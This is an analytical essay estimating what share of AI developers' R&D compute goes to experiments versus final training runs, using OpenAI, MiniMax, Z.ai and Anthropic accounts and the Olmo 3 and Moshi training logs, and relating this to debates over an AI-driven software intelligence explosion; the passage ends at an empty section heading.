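AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp differs from NormalCorp by a similar step in the other direction. The post estimates that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of its year or less. If that is right, better labour should help about as much between NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp, so AutomatedCorp would progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20 times.

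On this argument, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops helping at about the level of today's researchers. One possible explanation, from the post, is that very good thinkers might eventually identify the best experiments in advance and then gain nothing from more thought. But nobody knows how close today's companies are to that limit.

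A similar comparison came up in the discussion under *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum copy of Davidson's note. Davidson replied that sceptics do have some evidence about where today's companies stand, because those companies' researchers keep asking for more compute, whereas researchers who thought very slowly would not have time to use the chips they already had.

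One commenter raised a more serious problem with the SlowCorp comparison. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but only a week, which is too short for a normal pre-training run. It would struggle mainly because AI companies have adapted their methods to the current ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had so few people would have developed training runs that finish in a day and automated its hyperparameter searches. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much labour matters, and the tenfold estimate is probably too high as a guide to what AutomatedCorp would gain.

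### The split as a choice

The same criticism implies that the balance between experiments and final runs depends partly on how companies organise themselves, and that they could change it. Several writers hold parts of this position, but none defends all of it.

A commenter on Davidson's note observed that a company whose spending on each model rises from $1 million to $100 million can still spend an extra 50% on 500 experiments, each a thousandth of the size of the final run. If large experiments become scarce, that is partly because companies prefer larger final runs. A commenter in the discussion of *Slow corporations* suggested that a company could deliberately train a smaller model, of about 10²⁵ FLOP, so that it could run many experiments close to full size. That might mean using 1,000 times less training compute, a loss the commenter guessed was equivalent to a little over four years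 of algorithmic progress.

How much research compute a company can avoid also depends on its position in the market. Denain and Wu list several ways for followers to avoid experiments. Followers can read publications and hear rumours, train on data that leading models generate, study a model's behaviour to infer how its developers built it, or learn that something is possible and concentrate on it. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, sometimes using several times less training compute.

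If copying removed most of the need for experiments, followers would spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu find a larger share at one Chinese company, MiniMax, but not clearly at another, Z.ai, and both still spend more on exploration than on final runs. They consider three companies too few to settle the question. The information that leaks out may be too incomplete to serve as a recipe, or followers may choose to use the compute they save for their own experiments.

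Companies could also run more experiments if each one took less compute or coding time. Researchers in the Forethought interviews said that coding time usually limits small experiments, so faster coding would allow many more of them. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, and each experiment uses 3 units and raises the value of every unit left for the final run by 5% on average. The lab does best with 13 experiments, which use 39 units. If better judgement halves the compute each experiment needs, the lab does best with 46, which use 69 units. The final run is then about half the size, but the model is worth about two and a half times as much.

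The result reverses if good ideas run out. Suppose the first ten experiments each bring a 5% gain and later ones bring only 1%. The lab then runs ten experiments whether each takes 3 units of compute or 1.5, so its information compute falls from 30 units to 15. Whether better judgement leaves more compute for building therefore depends on whether ideas get harder to find, as the sceptics themselves assume. A large share of compute going to experiments is also poor evidence of bad judgement, because a lab with excellent judgement and plenty of ideas would use a lot of compute on experiments too.

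### Where the disagreement lies

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as information. One researcher in the Forethought interviews thought the best use of a huge AI workforce would be to write training data for the next model. Denain and Wu would count the compute used to generate this synthetic data as exploration, though most of it would go toward building the model.

The amount of compute that better judgement can save depends as much on the share spent gathering information as on the researchers' skill. Judgement good enough to remove half of the compute spent on gathering information would free 45% of total R&D compute if that share is 90%, but only 17% if it is a third.

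Everyone in the debate thinks judgement can avoid some research compute, and the optimists accept that there may be a limit to how much. They disagree about how far today's researchers are from that limit. An answer also has to count the compute used to exercise that judgement. In the *Slow corporations* scenario, running the AI researchers takes a fifth of the company's compute.

The writers differ least over whether the compute that builds the final model is fixed. It is fixed for a given training recipe, but recipes improve. An earlier report that Davidson co-wrote, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Each new generation still takes time to train. A Forethought note of March 2025, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence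 Explosion?*, estimates that retraining would make an explosion take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30.

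## Shares estimated from company accounts

The strongest evidence that companies spend most of their R&D compute on something other than final training runs comes from their accounts. An analyst takes a company's spending on R&D compute over about a year and subtracts the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models it released. The remainder, as a fraction of the total, is the development share. Outsiders have to estimate the cost of final runs because companies rarely publish it.

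### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on reports in *The Information* and *The New York Times* about financial documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. The reported figures were $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for running models for customers, and $1 billion for research compute, which OpenAI amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so $2 billion amortised over two years appears as $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and therefore put the year's research compute at $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion of R&D compute.

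The two-year amortisation schedule is a guess. If research compute cost only the $1 billion charged, the total would be $4 billion, and if OpenAI amortised over three years, it would be $6 billion. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had about $3.7 billion of revenue in 2024 and made large losses, so it must have spent much more than $4 billion, which fits with compute spending of around $6 billion.

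Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. It chose this period because companies usually release a model some months after paying for its training. The main models were GPT-4o, the video model Sora Turbo, an early version of the reasoning model o3, and GPT-4.5.

GPT-4.5 probably cost more than all the others together. Epoch AI had better evidence about the computers that trained it than about the number of operations they performed. It used satellite images and an outside estimate of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, to estimate how many Nvidia H100 chips were available. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024. The cost is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run in hours and the price of a GPU-hour.

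| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 63,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 122 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $2.12 | $3.00 |
| GPU-hours | 86 million | 185 million | 396 million |
| Cost | $130 million | $390 million | $1.2 billion |

The low and high inputs are Epoch AI's 10th and 90th percentiles, and the middle column uses the geometric mean of each pair. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, there is about an 80% chance that the run cost between $200 million and $750 million.

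For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations and converted it to dollars. It put GPT-4o at 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the middle of that range costs about $50 million at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour. The reasoning models started from existing base models, so Epoch AI assumed each needed only 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. The final runs together cost about $0.5 billion, or 9.6% of R&D compute. Under other amortisation assumptions, the share is 12% (of a $4 billion total) or 8% (of $6 billion).

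OpenAI's $3 billion "training" line is six times the estimated cost of its final runs, and even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 is well under half of the $3 billion. OpenAI must have counted a lot of other work as training, such as large experiments, failed runs and models it never released. Treating the whole line as final runs would wrongly put their share of R&D compute at 60%.

### Two Chinese companies

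In January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese AI companies, listed their shares in Hong Kong. Their prospectuses disclosed what they had spent on R&D compute, and both had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could repeat the estimate with better data. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. For Z.ai, they used spending from July 2024 to June 2025 and models released between October 2024 and September 2025.

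Epoch AI's database supplied the number of operations for most of the models, but converting these to dollars requires the utilisation and price, which the companies do not disclose. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour and 15% to 35% utilisation, a pre-training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could have cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

They used a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing random values for the uncertain inputs 50,000 times and recalculating the total each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. In each draw, they applied the same utilisation and price to all the models, reasoning that these mostly reflect market conditions at the time. If each model had its own values, high and low draws would partly cancel out, and the total would look more certain than it is.

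| Company | R&D compute | Cost of final runs | Final runs as a share | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |
| MiniMax without its video models | $141 million | $17 million | 12.2% | 87.8% |

The last row is included because one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, accounts for much of MiniMax's total. MiniMax disclosed too little to estimate the model's cost precisely, so Denain and Wu give a median of $18 million with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue. At $51 million, final runs would account for nearly half of MiniMax's R&D compute.

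Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. Denain and Wu note that this is a lower bound, since they removed Hailuo's final runs but not the experiments that led to them. If a third of MiniMax's R&D compute went to Hailuo, in line with its share of revenue, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

Some of the inputs are also inconsistent. For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu give a utilisation of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, and the same training would cost about three times as much with the second range. Epoch AI's own breakdown of company spending gives MiniMax $142 million of R&D compute for the first nine months of 2025, while Denain and Wu use $141 million for a twelve-month period that includes those nine months. If the nine-month figure is right and MiniMax spent another $30 million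 in the last quarter of 2024, final runs would account for 18.5% of R&D compute spending instead of 22.6%.

Z.ai's figure covers only fees paid to outside computing services, but Z.ai also owns and leases some equipment. Its total R&D compute was therefore somewhat larger than estimated, and the share used for final runs was somewhat smaller.

These problems make the differences between the companies hard to interpret, but they don't overturn the finding that final runs took a minority of spending at all three.

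### Do followers spend less on experiments?

Denain and Wu's catch-up hypothesis is that followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. If so, followers should have higher final-run shares.

Suppose a follower needs the same final runs as OpenAI, relative to its size, and copying saves it only some of the rest of its R&D compute. It would have to skip about a quarter of OpenAI's other R&D compute to reach Z.ai's share of 12.3%, and nearly two thirds to reach MiniMax's 22.6%.

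There is some independent evidence that MiniMax learned from a leader. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign, more than it attributed to the Chinese companies DeepSeek or Moonshot. The evidence for Z.ai is much weaker. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web.

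Distillation also distorts the comparison. A company that trains on answers from a competitor's model is using data generated on the competitor's chips. A developer that generated the same data itself would record that compute as R&D. MiniMax's share could therefore look high partly because some of the compute used to build its model ran on Anthropic's chips, even if MiniMax ran as many experiments as anyone else.

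The comparison is weak for other reasons too. MiniMax's share is barely higher once Hailuo is excluded, and the interval for its remaining models includes the central estimates for both OpenAI and Z.ai. The companies make different products, and OpenAI's figures are for an earlier period, when reasoning models had just appeared. Testing the hypothesis properly would require several years of figures from more companies at each distance from the frontier.

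### The filings of 2026

In March 2026, Denain and Wu hoped more data would come when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which also develops AI models, sold shares to the public. SpaceX listed in June, and OpenAI is now expected to follow next year, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI*. Anthropic published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October.

Anthropic's accounts show $8.9 billion for "compute and infrastructure" in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The research firm Sacra puts the figure at $9.9 billion for the third quarter alone. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an Epoch AI analysis from November, compares that quarter's rate of nearly $40 billion a year with $433 million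 in 2023.

Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. If R&D accounts for the rest, Anthropic spent at least about $6 billion on R&D compute in those six months, more than Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on it in all of 2024.

Epoch AI had earlier used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, a total of $6.8 billion. The prospectus shows combined spending of $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, including $2.0 billion in the third quarter. Epoch AI's total would therefore require about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, which is plausible for a company growing so fast. By Epoch AI's estimate, R&D's share was about 60% in 2025, so it seems to have risen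 in 2026.

This split doesn't show how much compute went to experiments, because R&D also includes final runs. Revenue per dollar of compute, the figure Anthropic wants investors to watch, combines even more uses of compute. An outsider would have to estimate the cost of Anthropic's final runs, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5, and that would be harder. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has software that distributes its work among chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD at several cloud providers. An estimate therefore couldn't rely on photographs of one cluster or a single price for compute.

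The figures available for the other two companies are no more help:

- OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 reached the public through the press. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter, gives $34 billion of costs, close to half of them paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. A payment to a supplier doesn't show what the chips were used for.
- SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing*. An earlier draft of its filing gave the cost of building its data centres, at $2.7 million per megawatt. These are prices for capacity and say nothing about research.

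None of these published figures separates final runs from experiments. The OpenAI estimate is still the only one for a frontier company, and it is old. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly seven times its estimated total for 2024. The split between final runs and experiments could easily have changed as the company grew.

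### How much of the remainder is information compute?

A development share of 90% includes some building compute, such as the compute for the synthetic data that the final run learns from and for the teacher models that the recipe calls for. Perfect foresight would therefore save less than 90% of R&D compute. Nobody has published how much of the development share is building compute. The table shows how the building share, meaning building compute as a fraction of R&D compute, depends on that amount.

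| Fraction of the remainder that is building compute | OpenAI | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% | 23% |
| A tenth | 19% | 21% | 30% |
| A quarter | 32% | 34% | 42% |
| Half | 55% | 56% | 61% |

At OpenAI, the building share doubles from the first row to the second. The unknown fraction matters far more than the differences between companies that Denain and Wu tried to explain.

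The table assumes that every final run used the right recipe. If OpenAI could have built an equally good model with half the compute of GPT-4.5, the first figure in the OpenAI column would fall from 10% to about 6%. This correction is always small because final runs make up a small share of the total. Errors in classifying the remainder could be much larger, and correcting them would only raise the building share. The development share is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on information compute than as an estimate of it.

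Unreleased models largely determine how far the true experiment share is below the limit, because Denain and Wu's method counts their training in the total but not among the final runs. Suppose one of OpenAI's unreleased models in 2024 was a teacher that its later models needed. Counting it as building compute would raise the building share by one percentage point if it cost as much as GPT-4o, and from 9.6% to about 17% if it cost as much as GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had instead trained an unreleased model of the same size to test an idea, the building share would stay at 9.6%, though the accounts would look the same in both cases.

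Denain and Wu also left out models that companies sell to customers without releasing them publicly. They think this matters little, because companies probably made these models by giving the base models behind their public ones a small amount of extra training.

Synthetic data is the other large unknown. OpenAI's 2024 models may have used much less of it than Olmo 3. By 2026 the remainder would also include the compute used to run AI agents as researchers.

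The final run's share of a company's compute in a given year can also differ from its share of the compute behind a single model, because a model's experiments come before its final run. Suppose that a company's compute triples every year, and that the experiments for each model take place a year before its final run and use as much compute as that run. The final run then accounts for half of the compute behind every model. But in any one year, the company uses three times as much compute on experiments for the next model as on the current model's final run, so its accounts show a final-run share of 25%. Both figures are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A competitor who copied the finished recipe would avoid using half of the model's compute, while a company that could suddenly predict the results of all its experiments would free three quarters of this year's compute.

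The one-quarter lag that Epoch AI and Denain and Wu use allows for only part of this effect, and its length is a guess. When spending triples in a year, moving the spending window by three months changes the total by about a third, so OpenAI's 9.6% could be anywhere from 7% to 13%. Z.ai's spending grew even faster. According to Epoch AI, it spent $183 million in the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of Denain and Wu's $216 million for the previous six months.

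Finally, these are shares of spending, which overstate the experiments' share of FLOP because experiments run at lower utilisation. If OpenAI's other R&D work ran at half the utilisation of its final runs, the final runs would make up about 17% of its FLOP instead of 9.6%. But chip time matters more than FLOP for estimating how much compute foresight could free, because avoiding unnecessary experiments would also free the time that chips sit idle between them.

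Spending is also an unreliable measure of chip time. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, about half of its compute bill. The company said this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If it cost twice as much per chip-hour, it took about half the money but provided only about a third of the chip-hours. A company that ran its experiments on short-term chips and its final runs on cheaper long-term ones would therefore appear to use a larger share of its compute for experiments than it did.

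## Shares counted from the training logs of open models

A company's accounts show what it paid for computing power but not what each job was for. Training logs are more direct, because a cluster's scheduling software records every job, the number of chips it used and how long it ran. Researchers with a lab's logs can add up the chip-hours and, if they can identify the runs that led to the released model, calculate the development share without guessing at prices or utilisation.

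Few labs publish such totals. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, an October 2026 technical report, lists about 53,000 GPU-hours for the runs that led to the released model and leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations, as is usual. A reader can estimate the compute needed to repeat those runs, but not how much the developers used to find the recipe. Two other labs, the Allen Institute for AI and the French lab Kyutai, have published much fuller records.

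### A count from 2019

One of the first such counts appeared in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), which used the logs of all the training behind a 2018 model that analyses the grammar of sentences. Training the model once took 120 GPU-hours. The whole project ran 4,789 jobs over 172 days and used 239,942 GPU-hours, about 2,000 times as much.

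The ratio is so high because the model was small. The average job took about 50 GPU-hours, more than 40% of a full training run, so the team could test its ideas at close to full size. The ratio of development compute to final-run compute is the number of experiments times their average size as a fraction of the final run, which here is 4,789 × 0.42, or about 2,000. No developer could run thousands of experiments at that relative scale if its final run took months on a thousand chips, so the 2019 figure is a poor guide to large models. The same formula helps explain the later studies.

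Strubell and colleagues also estimated that tuning the finished model for a new dataset would take 24 jobs, or 2,880 GPU-hours. A team starting from the published design would therefore still need to run some experiments, but these would use only about 1% of the original compute.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

The Olmo 3 project used 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues found that 6.85 million of these (82.2%) went to development, which they define as the hyperparameter searches, failed runs, data experiments and ablations that came before the final runs. The final runs took the other 1.49 million and covered both model sizes, each in a reasoning version and a version that answers directly.

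| Stage | Total, thousand GPU-hours | Final runs, thousand GPU-hours | Development share | Development as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,074 | 1,285 | 68.5% | 2.2 |
| Mid-training, data mixing and long-context extension | 2,481 | 62 | 97.5% | 39 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300 | 21 | 92.9% | 13 |
| Preference optimisation | 67 | 2 | 97.1% | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning: trainer | 503 | 36 | 92.9% | 13 |
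| Reinforcement learning: generator | 910 | 80 | 91.3% | 10 |
| All stages | 8,335 | 1,485 | 82.2% | 4.6 |

Pre-training accounts for 86% of the compute in the final runs but only about half of the compute in the whole project. The final mid-training runs used very little compute, but the experiments behind them used more than a third of all development compute.

Each added stage needs its own trials, because its data and settings have to suit the model from the previous stage. For mid-training, Ettinger and colleagues first tested data sources one at a time, training briefly on 5 or 10 billion tokens with and without the new source. They then combined the promising sources into a candidate mixture of 100 billion tokens and trained on all of it. A mixture that improves the base model might still be a poor starting point for post-training, so they also ran supervised fine-tuning on the candidates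 and tested the results.

The team went through five rounds of candidate mixtures. It also ran full-length trials to answer particular questions, such as what happens if the mixture leaves out mathematics and code or includes text containing benchmark questions. The team was developing mid-training alongside pre-training, so these trials had to start from earlier, unfinished base models.

The multiplication from the 2019 study shows why the later stages have such high development shares. The final pre-training run of the larger model took 1.05 million GPU-hours, too many to repeat for a comparison, so the team tested pre-training ideas on small models. A complete mid-training run of the same model took about 14,500 GPU-hours, so the team could run trials at full size. Each trial added as much to the development total as a final mid-training run.

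Even so, the totals are larger than a reader would expect from the published descriptions. Development for mid-training and data mixing used as much compute as 500 complete mid-training runs of the 7-billion-weight model. Development for pre-training used as much compute as 12 complete pre-training runs of that model, or about 4,700 of the largest small-scale data experiments the team describes. Morrison and colleagues do not report the number or size of the runs, so it is unclear whether most of the compute went to a few large runs or to thousands of small ones.

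### The rise since the 2025 study

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), a similar count by the same group, covered the institute's earlier models, which had between 20 million and 13 billion weights. The 2026 study compares its 82% with a development share of about 50% in the earlier work and attributes the increase to the extra stages of training.

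The 50% figure is not development's share of the total. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues reported that development had about 50% of the impact of the final training runs, or about a third of the combined impact. Development used 459 megawatt-hours of energy and final training used 913. Development's share of GPU-hours was 41%, or 680,000 out of 1.65 million. On a like-for-like basis, the share therefore rose from 41% to 82%, which is more than the rise reported in the 2026 study.

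The 2025 total for final training also includes six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. They used 84 megawatt-hours. Counting them as development raises development's share of the energy from 33% to 40%, which still leaves a big increase to explain.

Extra stages explain less of the increase than the 2026 study implies. In Olmo 3, pre-training alone has a development share of 68.5%, compared with 41% for the whole of the earlier project, so most of the rise happened in a stage that both projects had. Adding mid-training raises the share to 79%, and adding all of post-training raises it to 82%.

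One likely reason is that the 2025 study spread its development compute over seven released models, including four successive versions or variants of a 7-billion-weight model, while Olmo 3 has two base models. If a lab reuses what it learns across many releases, each release adds to the final-run total without needing a new set of experiments, and the development share falls. The institute may also have tried more ideas for Olmo 3. The published totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

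### Synthetic data and the building share of Olmo 3

The 82.2% excludes the synthetic data that the team generated on the Frontier supercomputer, although most of that work is building compute. Adding the Frontier hours directly would be misleading, because they count each half of a two-part AMD chip as a separate GPU. Each half draws about 200 watts, compared with about 600 for one of the Nvidia chips that trained the models.

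Energy is a fairer common unit, though still only a proxy for computing work. Morrison and colleagues report carbon emissions for all three categories and convert energy to carbon at the same rate throughout, so the emissions are proportional to the energy. Final training runs emitted 647 tonnes, development 2,757 tonnes and data generation 675 tonnes, excluding emissions from manufacturing the chips.

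| How data generation counts | Building compute, tonnes | Total, tonnes | Building share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out altogether | 647 | 3,404 | 19% |
| In the total, but not as building compute | 647 | 4,079 | 16% |
| Half as building compute | 985 | 4,079 | 24% |
| All as building compute | 1,322 | 4,079 | 32% |

The second row matches the method Denain and Wu used for company accounts. The last row is closest to the definition of building compute, but it is somewhat too high if the team threw away whole batches of text. Building compute also includes some of the compute on Frontier, which went to filtering out reinforcement learning problems the model already solved too often.

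The development total must include some work that foresight would not have prevented, such as repeating jobs after hardware faults. If that work were a tenth of development, counting it as building would raise the building share from 32% to 39%. The smaller released model, which used 18% of the GPU-hours in the final runs, was partly an experiment for the larger one. Someone interested only in the larger model would count some of those hours as information compute, which would lower the building share.

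It is also hard to classify a single job from a log. The finished reasoning model combines the weights of two fine-tuning runs that used different learning rates, and Morrison and colleagues count both in the final-run total. Two of the four runs in the learning-rate search were therefore building compute, whereas a simple search for the best setting would have left only one. The mid-trained version of the larger model also merges two runs, which differ only in their random seeds, because the merged model scored better than either.

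### Moshi, a new kind of model

Kyutai's Moshi is a speech-to-speech model with 7 billion weights that holds conversations in real time. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) used Kyutai's internal logs to sort 3,534 training runs by purpose. Developing Moshi took nine months and 3.26 million GPU-hours, equivalent to 372 GPUs running for a year.

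Moshi has four parts, which Kyutai developed separately:

- a text-only language model called Helium, whose weights are the starting point for the main model
- a tokenizer, which converts sound into tokens and back
- the main model, which listens and speaks
- a data generator, which turns written scripts into spoken conversations for fine-tuning

The 3,534 runs cover everything except Helium, for which Kyutai supplied only the totals. Final training of all four parts took less than 4% of the compute.

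| Purpose | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Design, tuning and directions that Kyutai later dropped | 71% |
| Ablations and safety analyses | 11% |
| Failed runs | 10% |
| Debugging | 4% |
| Final training | under 4% |

Excluding Helium, 13% of the runs used 89% of the GPU time, and 19 runs alone used 30%. Another 42% of the runs used less than one GPU-day each and a negligible amount together. Saving compute on a project like this would depend on good judgement about a few hundred large runs, because wasting most of the small ones would add little to the total.

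Kyutai discarded 1,472 runs because of bugs, bad settings or poor designs, but it stopped most of them quickly, and only four used more than one GPU-year. Of its 80 ablation runs, 13 used more than that. As a result, the ablations and safety analyses used about as much compute as all the failed runs.

### Novelty and cheap trials

The four parts of Moshi differ greatly in how much compute their development took relative to their final training. The total was about 6.5 times the final training for Helium, a fairly standard language model, and about 40 times for the main model. López-Rauhut and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to novelty.

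| Part of Moshi | Stage | Final run as a share of total | Total as a multiple of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | All training | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Data generator | Post-training | 10.6% | 9 |
| Data generator | Fine-tuning | 8.2% | 12 |
| Main model | Pre-training | 3.9% | 26 |
| Main model | Fine-tuning | 2.0% | 50 |
| Main model | Post-training | 0.9% | 110 |
| Tokenizer | All training | 0.9% | 110 |

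The reasoning is that developers of text models can draw on years of published work, including scaling laws. Nobody had comparable results for speech-to-speech models, so Kyutai had to run more of its experiments at scale.

Pre-training Kyutai's main model took 35% of the project's compute, or about 130 GPU-years. The final pre-training run used 3.9% of that, or about five GPU-years, and runs of more than five GPU-years used 43%. Kyutai therefore pre-trained the main model at roughly full size up to 11 times, whereas the Olmo team tested its pre-training recipe on smaller models.

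The data generator, a variant of the main model with slightly different post-training, offers a cleaner test because Kyutai developed it with the same methods once the main model was working. Total post-training compute was about 110 times that of the final run for the main model and 9 times for the data generator. Most of the difference is probably due to what Kyutai had learned the first time. This is the best evidence in the logs that knowing a recipe replaces experiments, although the second project still used far more compute than its final run.

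A high development share can mean that the developer was trying something new, but it can also mean that the final run was small enough to repeat many times. López-Rauhut and colleagues class the tokenizer as one of the standard parts, yet its final training has one of the lowest shares in the table, probably because training a tokenizer takes so little compute that Kyutai could train many complete versions. The same probably applies to preference optimisation in Olmo 3, a well-established method with a development share of 97%.

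Only the first of these matters much for the whole budget. All preference optimisation in Olmo 3, including every trial, took less than 1% of the GPU-hours. Pre-training Moshi's main model took more than a third of that project's compute, and the difference there was due to novelty.

### What foresight would have removed from Moshi

With perfect foresight, Kyutai could have skipped the largest category in its logs, tuning and directions that the lab later dropped, which is clearly information compute. It could also have skipped most of the failed runs. Runs failed mainly because of bad settings, unsuitable designs and bugs, and a developer that knew the recipe would have avoided at least the first two. Debugging is harder to classify, but it is only 4% of the total.

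The classification matters most for ablations and safety analyses. Kyutai did most of this work after training the final model, so the results could not have changed that model. Researchers run such ablations to show readers and reviewers which parts of a design produced the result. A lab that publishes its work needs them even if it already knows the answers, but a company that kept its methods secret would have less reason to run them.

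| Compute that foresight would not remove | Share of Moshi's compute |
|---|---|
| Final training only | about 4% |
| Final training, ablations and safety analyses | about 15% |
| The same, plus debugging | about 19% |

The 15% is a generous upper figure for the building share. The logs put safety analyses and ablations in one category, and López-Rauhut and colleagues say that most of its compute went to large pre-training ablations. Safety analyses, which are arguably harder to avoid, were probably a small part of it. For a developer that did not intend to publish, the building share would be much nearer 4%.

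The study also leaves out the compute used to acquire and process data. This probably includes the compute Kyutai used to generate 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation for fine-tuning Moshi. As with Olmo 3, counting it would raise the building share, but there is no published figure for the increase.

The training runs also include a smaller amount of compute that gathered information. Kyutai regularly paused training to test the model, and these checks took 10% of the compute in the logged runs. About a quarter of the main evaluation compute went to generating samples for people to judge. Some of this checking probably happened during the final runs too. A developer who knew the results in advance could have skipped most of it, but 10% of the final runs' 4% share is too small to make a practical difference.

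### Small open labs as a guide to frontier companies

Morrison and colleagues see the company estimates as support for their own, because their 82% falls within the range of 77% to 90% that Denain and Wu found. It is encouraging that two such different methods agree, but the results for other open projects vary much more. Final training took 59% of the GPU-hours in the 2025 study of the institute's models and less than 4% for Moshi. López-Rauhut and colleagues cite 31% for BLOOM, an earlier open language model, although that figure covers only the cluster that ran its final training. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) describes a much smaller project on adapting image models, in which the final runs took less than 15%.

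Much of the variation comes from differences in which experiments each study counts as part of a project. Kyutai was a new lab, so Moshi's logs cover nearly everything it had to learn. Ettinger and colleagues started with largely the same architecture and settings as their institute's previous model, and the experiments behind those choices appear in the earlier project's total. Company accounts partly avoid this problem because they include all the research done in a given year, whichever model it was for.

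Scale is a more serious obstacle to generalising from these projects. At $2 a GPU-hour, the whole Olmo 3 project would have cost about $17 million, excluding synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent 300 times as much on R&D compute in 2024. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on one final run cannot repeat it ten times, as Kyutai in effect did, so its experiments must be smaller relative to the final run.

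This could affect post-training in particular. The final reinforcement learning runs for Olmo 3 took only 115,000 GPU-hours, compared with 1.28 million for pre-training, and the team was able to use 11 times as much compute on development as on those final runs. If a frontier company's reinforcement learning runs approach the size of its pre-training runs, it will have to test new ideas on a smaller scale, and development's share of the compute for that stage should fall.

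Other differences raise the share. A frontier company has many more researchers with ideas to test, and it has no leader to copy. Epoch AI notes, though, that MiniMax and Z.ai spent heavily on experiments despite copying. Open labs can also learn from published work, but the Olmo 3 figures show that developing a well-documented kind of model can still take several times the compute used to train the final version.

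The logs are probably most useful for showing how the share of compute used for final training changes with the kind of work. When a company is refining a familiar method, its share should be closer to Kyutai's for Helium, which was around 15%. When it takes up a new method, as OpenAI did with reasoning models in 2024, its share should be closer to Kyutai's lower figure for the main model. OpenAI's estimated 9.6% for that year lies between the two, which fits this account but hardly proves it. If the account is right, the share would vary from year to year within the same company, and an estimate for 2024 could be well off for 2026 even if nothing else had changed.

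Neither the Olmo 3 nor the Moshi study has a category for compute that runs AI agents as researchers, because people did most of the research. Morrison and colleagues expect automated research to raise development costs further, since agents can try many more variations of a recipe than people can. Whether it also lowers the share of compute that builds the final model depends on how many of the extra experiments a company runs because they are informative, rather than only because its agents can launch them.

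## How far better judgement can replace experiments

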